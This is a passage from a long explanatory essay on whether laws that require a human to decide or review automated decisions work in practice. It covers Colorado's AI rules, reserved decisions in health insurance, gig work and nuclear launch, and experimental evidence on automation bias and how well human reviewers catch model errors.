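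Two of the draft's examples show why the kind of review matters. In one, a property company's system decides not to renew a tenant's lease, partly because of past violations of the rental agreement. An investigation had cleared the tenant of some of them, but the system never received that information. Rerunning the system would not correct the error, so the reviewer has to read the tenant's evidence. Similarly, in the cleaner's case, checking that the model ran normally would not reveal that $800 of her income was back wages.

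In the other example, a shop refuses a customer its credit card. The reviewer confirms that the system worked as intended and that the customer's credit score was below the threshold, and may stop without examining the underlying evidence. This is sensible if the score is right, but it is hard to reconcile with the Act's requirement to consider primary evidence, because a reviewer who checks only that the system worked has more or less accepted its output.

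The Act limits the right to what is "commercially reasonable". The August draft required the deployer to prove that a review would be unreasonable, based on factors such as the review's cost, the size of the business and the harm to the person. It presumed that a review was reasonable after a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need. According to PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), the adopted rules also set out when a company may decline a request, and they cover decisions about existing loans and debts.

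### Objections, and a law on hold

In the October draft, the presumption arose when a decision-maker had seen the output and made a decision consistent with it. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, objects that this confuses correlation with causation. The presumption would apply to a trained reviewer who independently reached the same conclusion as the tool, just because the tool was accurate. Employers would then have less reason to pay for human review.

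The first half of this objection is right, and the SCHUFA ruling left the same difficulty unresolved. A manager's agreement with the output proves very little by itself. But somebody has to bear the uncertainty, and only the employer can easily record what its manager read, which a rejected candidate can't find out. The adopted wording, as Staney quotes it, bases the presumption on whether the decision-maker saw the output. Whether the second half is right depends on how much evidence the attorney general demands. If a page of interview notes is enough, an honest employer loses little by keeping it.

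Crenshaw also wanted the rules to exclude tools that only apply fixed human criteria, such as an income limit, since these involve no discretion. The October draft already let deployers cite consistently applied cut-offs as a rebuttal. Neither approach would protect the cleaner, because the model miscounted her income before it applied the limit.

Other business groups criticised the threshold and the timetable. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, objected that Colorado's test covers far more than California's. AFSA (2026), which represents consumer lenders, warned that companies might have two months or less to recruit and train reviewers and give them access to the evidence. The privacy organisation EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay instead urged the attorney general to strengthen the rules.

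For now, nobody can enforce any of this. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that the AI company xAI sued over the earlier law in April 2026. According to Staney, a court order in that case suspends enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules. Staney also notes that the adopted rules were not yet final in early December.

Even without the lawsuit, enforcement would be weak. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, which gives the cleaner no new right to sue. Until 2030, a company notified of a violation it can fix has 60 days to do so, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 40% of one employee's time. An employer that has no record of its managers' reviews therefore runs a fairly small risk of being told to produce one.

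### A second source of evidence

Under California's Senate Bill 947, a 2026 measure on automated systems at work, an employer may not rely solely on such a system to discipline or dismiss a worker, and must corroborate its output with other information. The test concerns the evidence more than the person who decides, so a well-trained manager with full authority would still fail it if they consulted only the system's output.

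Suppose a warehouse system reports that a packer worked 30 per cent below target last week and recommends dismissal. A manager who has to corroborate this might check the maintenance log and find that the packer's conveyor was out of order for two days. Merely signing off on the recommendation would not have revealed the fault. Another report from the same scanners would only repeat the first, so a useful corroboration rule has to require information that could contradict it.

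### Who decided about the 900?

These tests are easiest to apply when one person considers one case, but many processes have several stages. Suppose an employer receives 1,000 applications for a job, a model screens out 900, and a manager carefully reads the remaining 100 and interviews ten. The manager has the time, the authority and other evidence, and would pass any of the tests above, but never saw the 900 applications that the model screened out.

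Reuben Binns and Michael Veale examined this problem in *Is that your final decision?* (2021), which covers Article 22 and what they call multi-stage profiling. They point out that an organisation can have adequate human involvement in general and still automate decisions for a subset of people. An early automated stage can also rule out outcomes that a person at a later stage might have chosen. The legal difficulty is determining what counts as "the decision". If it is the final choice of whom to hire, a human made it and the screening was only preparation, but if each rejection is a decision, the employer made 900 decisions by machine.

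The second reading is better because Article 22 protects individuals, and a person's review of one application does not mean that anyone considered another. The SCHUFA ruling supports this reading, at least by analogy, because a manager who opens only the files that the model passes on draws on its output about as strongly as anyone can. Binns and Veale, however, doubt that clear, fair and consistent interpretations are available for many realistic systems, partly because it is uncertain whether an early stage is "significant" for everyone it might affect or only for those it actually harms.

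An employer can argue fairly convincingly that a person decided about the 900 by choosing the screening criteria, if those criteria are a simple rule. If a hospital rejects every applicant without a nursing licence, its managers have decided that unlicensed applicants can't have the job, and the software only applies that decision. The argument is much weaker when a model ranks applicants by predicted performance and keeps the top 100. The employer chose the number 100, but nobody decided that a two-year career gap should put an applicant in 101st place. The ICO's 2024 audit of recruitment tools found that some let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, which is plainly improper.

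Colorado's rules address this case more directly than Article 22 does. The Act counts "constraining" a decision as a form of influence. According to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado releases proposed rulebook for AI assisted hiring and employment decisions* (2026), the August draft applied the presumption to outputs that narrow the set of options or set a threshold. In one of the draft's examples, an employer's system picks 10 of 87 applicants for interview, and the employer must notify the other 77 and explain their right to seek human review. The manager's interview notes could hardly rebut the presumption for those 77, because the notes cover only the 10 applicants who were interviewed.

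The right may still do little for them, because an employer can fill the post before the 45 days are up or argue that reviewing hundreds of rejections is not commercially reasonable. California's privacy rules favour employers even more. They generally require a business to offer either an opt-out from the automated decision or an appeal to a person. But Zweifel-Keegan notes that an employer need offer neither if it uses the tool only to assess ability for a hiring decision and the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination.

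The employer also cannot easily put a person back into the first stage. Reading the 900 rejected applications at five minutes each would take 75 hours, which is the work the employer bought the model to avoid. Reading a random 45 of them would take under four hours and could show that the model marks applicants down for career gaps, but it would leave 855 applicants whom no person had considered. Suppose 50 of the original 1,000 applicants were well suited to the job and the model forwarded 40 of them to the manager. Reading the 100 forwarded applications more carefully would not help the manager find the other ten.

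## Which decisions are kept for people, and why?

Colorado's Act lets an employer reject 77 applicants by machine if it tells them and offers a review where that is reasonable. But when a decision is reserved for people, a person must make it, and the organisation can't substitute a notice, an explanation or a promise of later review. The affected person usually can't waive this requirement, whereas explicit consent can override the ban in Article 22 of the GDPR. Machines may still do much of the preparation, so the effect of each reservation depends heavily on exactly what it forbids.

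### Care, therapy and work

An American health insurer can refuse to pay for treatment that it considers medically unnecessary. California already barred insurers' clerks from making such refusals, and the California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) extends that ban to software. Since January 2025, an AI or other tool may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. A doctor or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues must make that judgement, after considering the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's history and the individual circumstances. The tool may still compare the request with the insurer's criteria and summarise the file. A health plan that wilfully breaks the rule commits a crime.

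Other states have since set different limits. A 2025 Texas law bars insurers' reviewers from using an automated system to make an adverse decision "wholly or partly". Nebraska's law, in force since January 2026, only prohibits using an algorithm as the sole basis for a refusal. A doctor who gives some weight to the model's recommendation may therefore violate the Texas law but not Nebraska's.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025, reserves therapeutic conversations as well as decisions for people. Only licensed professionals may conduct therapy offered to the public, and they may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, detect emotions or communicate therapeutically with clients. A therapist can't have a chatbot reassure a client, even if the therapist reads the whole exchange later. AI may draft a treatment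 plan if the professional reviews and approves it. Fines reach $10,000 per violation.

The Act exempts self-help materials that do not purport to offer therapy, and a company selling a "wellness companion" will probably claim this exemption. That label may not be enough to qualify, because the Act defines therapy to include services that "improve" a person's mental health. The state licensing department's announcement, *Gov. Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (IDFPR, 2025), presents the law as a protection for patients.

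The European Union's Platform Work Directive covers couriers, drivers and others who get work through an app, including the self-employed. Under Article 10(5), a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's contract or account, or any other decision of equivalent detriment. The rule would clearly cover Uber's deactivations. Software may still assign jobs and set the pay for each one. If the app starts offering a courier two deliveries a day instead of twenty, the courier loses most of their income without being suspended, and has to argue that this is an equivalent detriment. The Article also doesn't specify how closely the person must study a file before suspending someone, so a dispute like the one over Uber's reviewers could easily recur.

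Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the Directive into national law. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, counted only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as having done so. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*, put the final number at four. Workers generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until their country passes a law to implement it, so in most of the EU, a courier locked out of their app must still rely on the GDPR.

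### Officials and judges

Germany limits full automation according to the kind of decision. Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act (*Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, published by the justice ministry, BMJ) lets an authority issue a decision entirely by machine only if a law permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Discretion is a choice about what to do once the legal conditions are met. A margin of assessment is room to judge whether an open-ended condition is met, such as whether a candidate is suited to the civil service.

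According to Ludwigs and Velling, a law modernising tax procedure introduced the section, which took effect in January 2017. Tax offices issue huge numbers of decisions that mostly follow fixed rules. Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden* similarly lets broadcasters automate a broadcasting fee notice if it involves no discretion or margin of assessment.

The hotel cleaner's claim illustrates the difference between fixed rules and choices, although German social benefits have their own provision. A machine could apply the fixed rule on whether back wages count as income. But the agency *may* excuse a late form, which is a choice, so an official would have to decide her claim whatever the outcome. The section covers only full automation. *Germany* (2026), a scholarly article on automated administration, treats decision support separately, so the section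 does not apply when an official accepts a machine's recommendation.

Recital 61 of the EU's AI Act states that AI may support judges but should not replace them, and that the final decision must remain "a human-driven activity". A recital explains a law but is not binding on its own. The binding part of the Act classifies tools that help judges research and interpret facts and law as high-risk, which makes them subject to the oversight duties due in December 2027. If a government tried to replace a judge with a model, a defendant would do better to invoke the older right to a hearing before an independent and impartial tribunal.

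### The use of force

Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense policy on autonomous weapons, requires these weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every strike. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes a 2018 government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, with no single level of judgment that fits every case. A weapon that selects and attacks its own targets can therefore comply if a commander exercised enough judgment in deciding where and when to release it. The directive does not cover cyber weapons, mines or unarmed drones.

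The current version dates from January 2023. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that President Trump ordered the Pentagon in June 2026 to rewrite it. A Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would have put the phrase about human judgement into law and made it more specific, by requiring systems to allow supervision by human operators, include ways to intervene or stop them, and keep records of how they selected targets.

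The same draft does keep one decision for people, because it would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". A president could still order a launch at targets that AI had chosen. A separate bill proposed by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would ban AI from choosing nuclear targets. The draft was not yet law in early December, when the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text.

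Congress has not yet passed a binding law on human control of nuclear weapons, so the United States relies mainly on policy statements, including two that carry no penalties. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. In the defence act for 2025, Congress declared that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action.

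### Free to approve, forbidden to refuse

Under SB 1120, any of an insurer's reviewers may approve a treatment, but only a clinician may refuse one on medical grounds. The law bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care but does not mention approving it, so insurers can apparently let software approve requests. This is not entirely clear, because the law also requires a clinician to make any "determination of medical necessity", and an approval could count as one. Similarly, under the Platform Work Directive, only a person may suspend a courier's account, but software may restore it.

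One reason is that a wrong refusal harms a patient who may be too ill to fight it, while a wrong approval mostly costs the insurer, which has the money and the motive to look for the mistake. An insurer also saves money when its tool is too strict, so it has less reason to correct the tool.

The asymmetry also saves labour. Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 requests a month, its model classifies 8,000 as plainly justified, and a clinician needs ten minutes to review each file. Reviewing every request would take about 1,670 hours, while reviewing only the 2,000 doubtful ones would take about 330. The other 8,000 patients can get an answer at once instead of waiting up to five business days, the limit California sets for ordinary requests.

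But nobody looks at those 8,000. If the model is wrong about 3 per cent of them, 240 patients a month get treatment they don't need, and some of it will be surgery or addictive drugs. Patients are unlikely to appeal against an approval. In the benefits agency, a claimant whom the model overpays for a year may later be told to repay money she has already spent on rent. Clinicians who see only files that the model has marked as doubtful may also come to expect a refusal before they start reading.

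Letting a machine approve requests but reserving refusals for people makes little sense where applicants compete for approvals. If a housing office has 100 flats and 500 applicants, a machine that approves 100 people has refused the other 400. The rule is also a poor guide where an approval could endanger somebody else, as with a gun licence, because a legislature that copied SB 1120 would leave the dangerous decision to the machine.

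### Can anyone write discretion down?

Defenders of keeping some decisions for people often begin with the need for discretion. They argue that nobody can list in advance everything that should matter to a decision, and that a fair decision has to take account of unlisted things, such as the cleaner's stay in hospital. They conclude that a person must decide, because a machine can apply only what its designers anticipated or its training data covered. The California Senate makes a medical version of this argument in material supporting SB 1120, saying that an algorithm "does not fully know and understand a patient's medical history and needs".

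The premise about machines is the weak one. Unlike a fixed formula, a current language model can read a hospital letter and weigh an excuse that no designer thought of. The insurer's doctor has usually never met the patient and also knows only what is in the file.

People also use discretion very unevenly. *Refugee Roulette*, a 2007 study by Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag, compared asylum decisions by American officials and judges. At the immigration court in Miami, Colombian applicants had a 5 per cent chance of success before one judge and 88 per cent before another. Differences between the applicants can hardly explain a gap that wide.

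A model can also be biased, and its bias reaches everyone it assesses, while a harsh judge affects only the cases in one courtroom. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Health care coverage* (2024), an analysis of SB 1120, grants that AI can be far more accurate than people but warns that it can reinforce human bias and make it look mathematically neutral. This is a good reason to test models but a weaker reason to prefer people, because an auditor can run a model on 10,000 pairs of files that differ only in the applicant's name and can't test a judge that way.

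A better argument for the German rule is that when a legislature writes that an agency "may" excuse lateness, it gives the choice to officials who answer to ministers and courts. If a model makes the choice, its developer has in effect set the policy for every claimant without having been given that power. The agency could publish its own policy on lateness and have the model apply it, but that would turn the discretion into a rule, which the legislature chose not to do. This argument holds even if the model is very good at judging excuses.

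### Reasons from someone answerable

Another argument is that the reasons given for a refusal should be the real ones, and that somebody should have to answer for them. On this view a person has to decide, because a machine can't lose a professional licence or give evidence under oath. SB 1120 partly puts this into practice by requiring an insurer that refuses a treatment in writing to give the patient's doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible.

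A person can give reasons and answer for a decision without having made it. Article 11 of the Platform Work Directive entitles workers to an explanation of any decision that an automated system takes or supports, and to a contact person with the authority to discuss it, while Article 10(5) reserves only the harshest decisions for people. A person's stated reasons are also not always the real ones. If the cleaner's adviser had access to the benefits model, he or she could change the cleaner's income from $1,400 to $600 and see whether the answer changed, but nobody can run that test on a caseworker.

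In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the law professor Aziz Huq made the best-known case against a general right to a human decision by the state. Huq considered people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the worry that machine decisions are poorly reasoned or not tailored enough to the individual, and the wider harms of algorithmic power. Huq concluded that none of these justifies such a right, because other remedies address them better. Huq tentatively preferred a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", roughly, one made by a system whose errors the state has measured and controlled.

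Huq's argument is convincing for tax bills and broadcasting fees, but less so for decisions to imprison or kill someone. Many people think that leaving such a decision to a machine fails to respect the person affected, however accurate the machine is. Accuracy figures can't refute that view, but they can show how many extra mistakes would result from keeping the decision with people. Anyone who holds the view should be willing to say how many they would accept.

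### Errors nobody can undo

One argument for keeping some decisions for people is that a machine should not be able to make a permanent mistake alone. A month's lost benefits can be restored on appeal, but a death can't be reversed. A faulty model can repeat a mistake many times before anyone notices, and a person might catch it or at least slow it down.

However, people's errors can be permanent too. If a clinician wrongly refuses more cancer treatments than a model would, reserving refusals for the clinician will lead to more deaths. Delay can also do permanent harm, which is why California gives insurers no more than 72 hours in urgent cases. SB 1120 requires insurers to ensure that a tool does not "directly or indirectly cause harm" to patients, a standard it does not set for their doctors. So irreversibility is mostly a reason to let the person or the model decide, whichever makes fewer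 serious mistakes, and to limit how many cases one fault can affect.

Nuclear launch is different because nobody can measure whether people or machines would decide better. An insurer can compare its model with its doctors on thousands of past requests, but there is no such record of nuclear crises. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. His judgement doesn't prove that people are reliable, since another officer might have passed the warning on. But a ban on letting machines launch nuclear weapons is sensible, because one error could kill millions and no test can establish a machine's error rate. The ban has little downside unless a country would need to launch faster than a person can decide.

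### A judge and a better forecast

Bail is a harder case because researchers have compared an algorithm with the judges who must by law make the decision. After an arrest in New York City, a judge decides whether the defendant awaits trial at home or in jail. In the period studied, state law required judges to consider the risk that the defendant would fail to return to court. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained an algorithm to predict that risk from the defendant's record and current charge.

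The comparison is difficult because nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court. Judges receive cases more or less at random but differ in strictness, so the researchers took the defendants whom lenient judges had released, used the algorithm to select which of them to jail until it was as strict as the harsher judges, and compared the results. In one simulation, the algorithm cut missed court appearances by up to 24.7 per cent with the same number of people jailed, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9 per cent with no more missed appearances. If judges jail 250 of every 1,000 defendants, a 41.9 per cent cut would keep about 105 people out of jail. The algorithm could also reduce racial disparities at the same time.

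The usual arguments for leaving a decision to a person are weak here. Judges see the defendant in person, which the algorithm can't, but the study suggests that what they saw made their predictions worse. Time in jail is also irreversible, and a defendant can lose a job or a home within weeks. A judge can give reasons, but these may not comfort a defendant who would have been released if the prediction had been more accurate.

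A defender of the judge can reply that a forecast is only part of the decision. A judge may hesitate to jail the only parent of a small child, even if the risk of a missed hearing is high. Kleinberg and colleagues recognised that judges may care about things their algorithm did not predict, and tested some of these. The gains are also simulated, and defendants or police might behave differently if an algorithm made the decisions. These are reasons to pilot the algorithm carefully, but they don't justify ignoring a difference of this size.

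The approve-but-not-refuse rule would partly solve this problem. The algorithm could release low-risk defendants immediately, but only a judge could send someone to jail, so some of the 105 people would go home. Judges would still make mistakes about the rest, and the algorithm might release somebody dangerous, especially as it was trained to predict missed hearings and not violence. Even so, this seems better than requiring a judge for every release. The argument for reserving jail decisions for judges is that only an answerable person should take away someone's liberty, and that argument doesn't apply to releasing a defendant.

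## Do human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

A human step makes decisions more accurate only if the person corrects more mistakes than they introduce. Let e be the share of outputs that are wrong, c the catch rate and f the false override rate. Reviewers who check everything correct e × c of all outputs and spoil (1 − e) × f of them, so review reduces errors only if:

e × c > (1 − e) × f

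In the earlier example, the benefits agency's model got 5 per cent of claims wrong, or 1,000 a month. Caseworkers with a catch rate of 60 per cent and a false override rate of 2 per cent cut those errors to 780. With a catch rate of 30 per cent, they would remove only 300 errors and add 380, leaving 1,080. The agency would then make fewer errors by sending out the recommendations without review. At the same false override rate, review reduces errors only if caseworkers catch more than 38 per cent of the model's mistakes.

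Review gets harder to justify as models improve. At an error rate of 5 per cent, the model makes 19 correct recommendations for every wrong one, so the catch rate must be more than 19 times the false override rate for review to reduce errors. At 1 per cent, it must be more than 99 times as high. Caseworkers who still changed 2 per cent of correct recommendations would then do harm even if they caught every error, because in 20,000 cases they would remove 200 mistakes and add 396.

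The formula treats all mistakes as equally harmful, but they seldom are. If failing to catch an error does five times as much harm as wrongly changing a correct output, the agency's caseworkers need to catch only about 8 per cent of errors for their review to be worthwhile. Even a fairly poor reviewer can be useful in cancer screening, where a missed tumour is far worse than an unnecessary second appointment.

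A high catch rate can also mislead. In-Mind gives the example of a hypothetical diagnostic tool that is right about 90 per cent of patients, and doctors who are right about 80 per cent. If the doctors always substitute their own diagnosis, and their mistakes are unrelated to the tool's, they correct 80 of the tool's 100 errors among 1,000 patients. But they also spoil 180 of its 900 correct diagnoses, which doubles the number of wrong ones to 200. To help, they would have to know when to overrule the tool.

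### Experiments with planted errors

Researchers can measure how often reviewers catch errors by planting some and counting how many the reviewers correct. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues did this with 27 radiologists in a 2023 experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography*. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks, and for each one saw a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

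When the suggestion was right, very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82.3 per cent of the time, but when it was wrong they did so only 45.5 per cent of the time. Among inexperienced radiologists, the figure dropped from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent. The share of correct ratings after a wrong suggestion is a catch rate, and the share of incorrect ratings after a right suggestion is a false override rate, so the results fit the formula:

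| Radiologists | Catch rate | False override rate | Expected wrong ratings in 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19.8% | 20.3% | 15.3 |
| Moderately experienced | 24.8% | 18.7% | 14.3 |
| Very experienced | 45.5% | 17.7% | 11.5 |

Accepting every suggestion would have produced 12 wrong ratings, so only the very experienced group did better than the supposed AI, and only slightly. If the system had been wrong 5 per cent of the time instead of 30, and reviewers' error rates on correct and incorrect suggestions had stayed the same, even that group would have got about 20 in every 100 ratings wrong, compared with 5 for the system alone.

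That calculation is hard on the radiologists. BI-RADS 1 and 2 both mean the image looks benign, for example, so confusing them may not change a patient's care. The experiment also had no group that read without suggestions, so it can't show how many of the 12 cases the radiologists would have got right unaided. As Sánchez points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, the system was simulated, its error rate was far higher than in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the answers. The experiment is good evidence that wrong suggestions can mislead experts, but not of how often this happens in a hospital.

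*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a later experiment on brain scans, did include unaided readings. Nine readers assessed 20 scans both with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that did not exist, inexperienced readers chose "unremarkable" in 19 of 30 ratings without AI and only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, while very experienced readers stayed at 19. The numbers are small, but experience again seems to offer some protection against the AI's errors.

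A missing alert can also mislead people. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71 per cent unaided to 39 per cent with AI. The researchers designed the study to include many AI errors, so the drop may not be as large in normal screening. Still, a benefits caseworker could make a similar mistake by reading only the lines the model highlights and overlooking the cleaner's back wages.

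Warnings and training do not reliably keep reviewers from being misled by wrong advice. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites research in which clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong advice even after learning that the system was unreliable. Sánchez describes a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Both groups in the trial could consult a language model's advice on six written cases, but the researchers had put serious errors into one group's advice on three of the cases. That group reasoned less accurately than the other. Since every participant had taken the course, the trial doesn't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

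People also follow bad advice from other people. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, physicians received the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount under both labels. Sequential two-person approval may carry the same risk, because the second person starts from the first person's conclusion.

Tests with planted errors show how people respond when a system fails, but a tool that occasionally misleads people may still help them overall. Radiologists in a large Swedish trial found more cancers with AI than without it. An older study, *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, had less favourable results. With AI, readers' sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell by 7 per cent, while their specificity (the share of healthy women they correctly cleared) rose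 by 28 per cent. They also spent about 13 seconds on each double reading instead of 21. A clinic could see this as better or worse overall, depending on how much more serious it considers a missed cancer than a false alarm.

### Better than people alone, worse than the better partner

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled the results of 106 experiments to test whether people and AI do better together. They measured differences in performance in standard deviations, using Hedges' g, so they could compare tests with different scales. By convention, a g of about 0.5 is a medium-sized difference. On average, human-AI combinations outperformed people alone by 0.64, but fell 0.23 short of whichever of the two did better alone.

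According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), people and AI working together beat the better of the two by 0.46 when people were more accurate than the AI, and fell short by 0.54 when the AI was more accurate. Apparently, people who were good at the task made better use of the AI's advice, while people who were worse at it than the AI overruled it too often or in the wrong places.

Those experiments mostly involved older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the data. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 results, because most researchers never tested the AI by itself. The agents may have misread some papers, as the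 team checked only 30 at each stage.

An organisation should choose its comparison according to what it does now. If the benefits agency's caseworkers currently decide every claim unaided, the first figure suggests giving them a model will improve their work. If the agency already has a model that is more accurate than its caseworkers, the second figure suggests involving the caseworkers may make decisions worse. Both figures are averages over very different tasks, including creative work where nobody approves or rejects an output. More than nine-tenths of the variation between results reflects real differences between the experiments rather than chance, so the agency can't assume the averages apply to its own caseworkers.

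In one trial, 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases, and half of the physicians had access to GPT-4. According to Sánchez, the median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The researchers suggested that physicians had written poor prompts or dismissed correct answers that contradicted their first impression, but did not test these explanations.

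However, in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a more recent randomised trial, students with a language model diagnosed patients more accurately than either unaided students or the model alone. Even fairly inexperienced people can therefore improve on a model's answers. But this result is uncommon, and students working on test cases had more reason to think about each one than an official with 200 files to clear.

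### Judges who overrule the score

Many American judges see a risk score before deciding whether to release a defendant, and are free to ignore it. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the research on how judges use such scores, including one randomised field trial, with 1,891 cases, of the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on nine factors. When judges could see the score, their decisions matched its recommendation 70 per cent of the time, but their error rates were not significantly different from when they could not see it.

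One likely reason is that the score wasn't very good. A further analysis of the trial found that following the score's recommendations would have produced more errors than the judges made unaided, partly because it recommended cash bail too readily. Judges who disregarded it may therefore have lost little. In the New York bail study, by contrast, a more sophisticated algorithm predicted missed hearings better than the judges did. Reviewers can have the same override rate whether the tool is good or poor.

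Judges also differ in how well they overrule the algorithm. A 2025 study of 62 judges by Angelova and colleagues, as described by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, found that some made better decisions than the algorithm would have. The researchers then collected information from the case reports that the algorithm did not have, such as aggravating circumstances and where the defendant lived. The better judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to jail defendants from other states, although an out-of-state address did little to predict whether someone would misbehave before trial.

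Both groups of judges had information that the algorithm lacked, but only the better group picked out the parts that mattered. Two caseworkers who read the cleaner's whole file could differ in the same way. One might notice the back wages, while the other might become suspicious because the cleaner had recently moved house. Giving a reviewer more information can raise the false override rate as well as the catch rate.

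Overrides can also bring in prejudice. When Virginia introduced risk scores for sentencing, judges' departures from the recommendations were more lenient for some groups, such as young defendants, but harsher for Black defendants. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pattern in Kentucky, where judges more often overrode a recommended default to impose harsher bond conditions on Black defendants than on comparable white ones. Some of these departures are not errors of prediction, because a judge who spares a 19-year-old may accept that the risk is high but still think prison would be wrong.

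Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see no sign that judges rely too heavily on these scores. In Virginia, the scores' influence declined over time. This eases the concern that judges rubber-stamp the scores, but judges who think independently can still be wrong, and the trial provides no evidence that showing judges the score made their decisions more accurate.

### Experts who do notice

The best-known evidence in favour of human review comes from child protection. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer calls about possible abuse or neglect see an algorithm's estimate of the child's risk and decide whether to open an investigation. *A case for humans-in-the-loop*, a 2020 study by Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues, examined cases in which the displayed score was wrong. According to Lee and colleagues, it found that call workers were less likely to follow the recommendation in these cases,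 even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

The workers followed the tool more when it was right and less when it was wrong, which is what an organisation wants from a human step. The older study is also more realistic than most, because the workers were handling actual calls. A later study in the same county found that the workers' decisions reduced the gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated to 9 per cent, compared with 20 per cent under the algorithm alone. That is evidence of a fairer distribution, but it does not by itself prove that the workers chose the right families.

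Lee and colleagues ran their own experiment at a selective American university during the 2022 admissions cycle. They built two models that were about equally good at predicting admission but often disagreed about individual applicants. For each of 19,545 applications, they randomly chose which model's score, from 1 to 10, the admissions officers would see. The models gave different scores to 14,305 applicants, so for each of these the officers saw either the higher or the lower score at random.

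When officers saw the higher score, an applicant's chance of admission rose by an estimated 0.42 percentage points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.21). The officers also had recommendation letters, which the models did not use, and the university never used the score to reject anyone automatically. The result is much more encouraging than the mammography experiment and suggests that an arbitrary difference between two models doesn't have to decide who gets into university.

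The experiment does not quite rule out an effect that would matter to applicants. The margin of error extends to about 1.1 percentage points, and only about 4 per cent of these applicants got in, so the higher score could have improved their chances by as much as a quarter. The two scores were also usually close, differing by about two points on average where they disagreed. The experiment can't provide a catch rate either, because nobody can say which applicants a university should have admitted. Officers might resist a misleading score and still make poor choices for other reasons.

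### Why some reviewers do better

Differences in who took part may partly explain why these findings conflict with the planted-error experiments. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited paid online workers for tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that did not find bias tested experts on the kind of task they normally do. A few studies did find bias among experts doing such tasks, but their evidence was much weaker.

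The mammography experiment does not fit this pattern well, because its participants were radiologists. Ziadeh and Knoche also compared studies that differed in many ways besides the participants, so they can't be sure that expertise made the difference. Sending the cleaner's claim to an experienced caseworker is sensible, but experience seems to help most when other conditions are also right.

One such condition is that the reviewer has information the model lacked. The radiologists had only the image, which the supposed AI had apparently already assessed. The judges who beat the algorithm used facts it did not have, and admissions officers could compare the score with letters the model had not processed. In a randomised trial of an advising programme at Georgia State University, researchers estimated that advisers had plausibly used information from outside the algorithm to choose about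 two-thirds of the students they helped. A caseworker who can telephone the cleaner's employer has a better chance of finding the back wages than one who sees only the model's summary.

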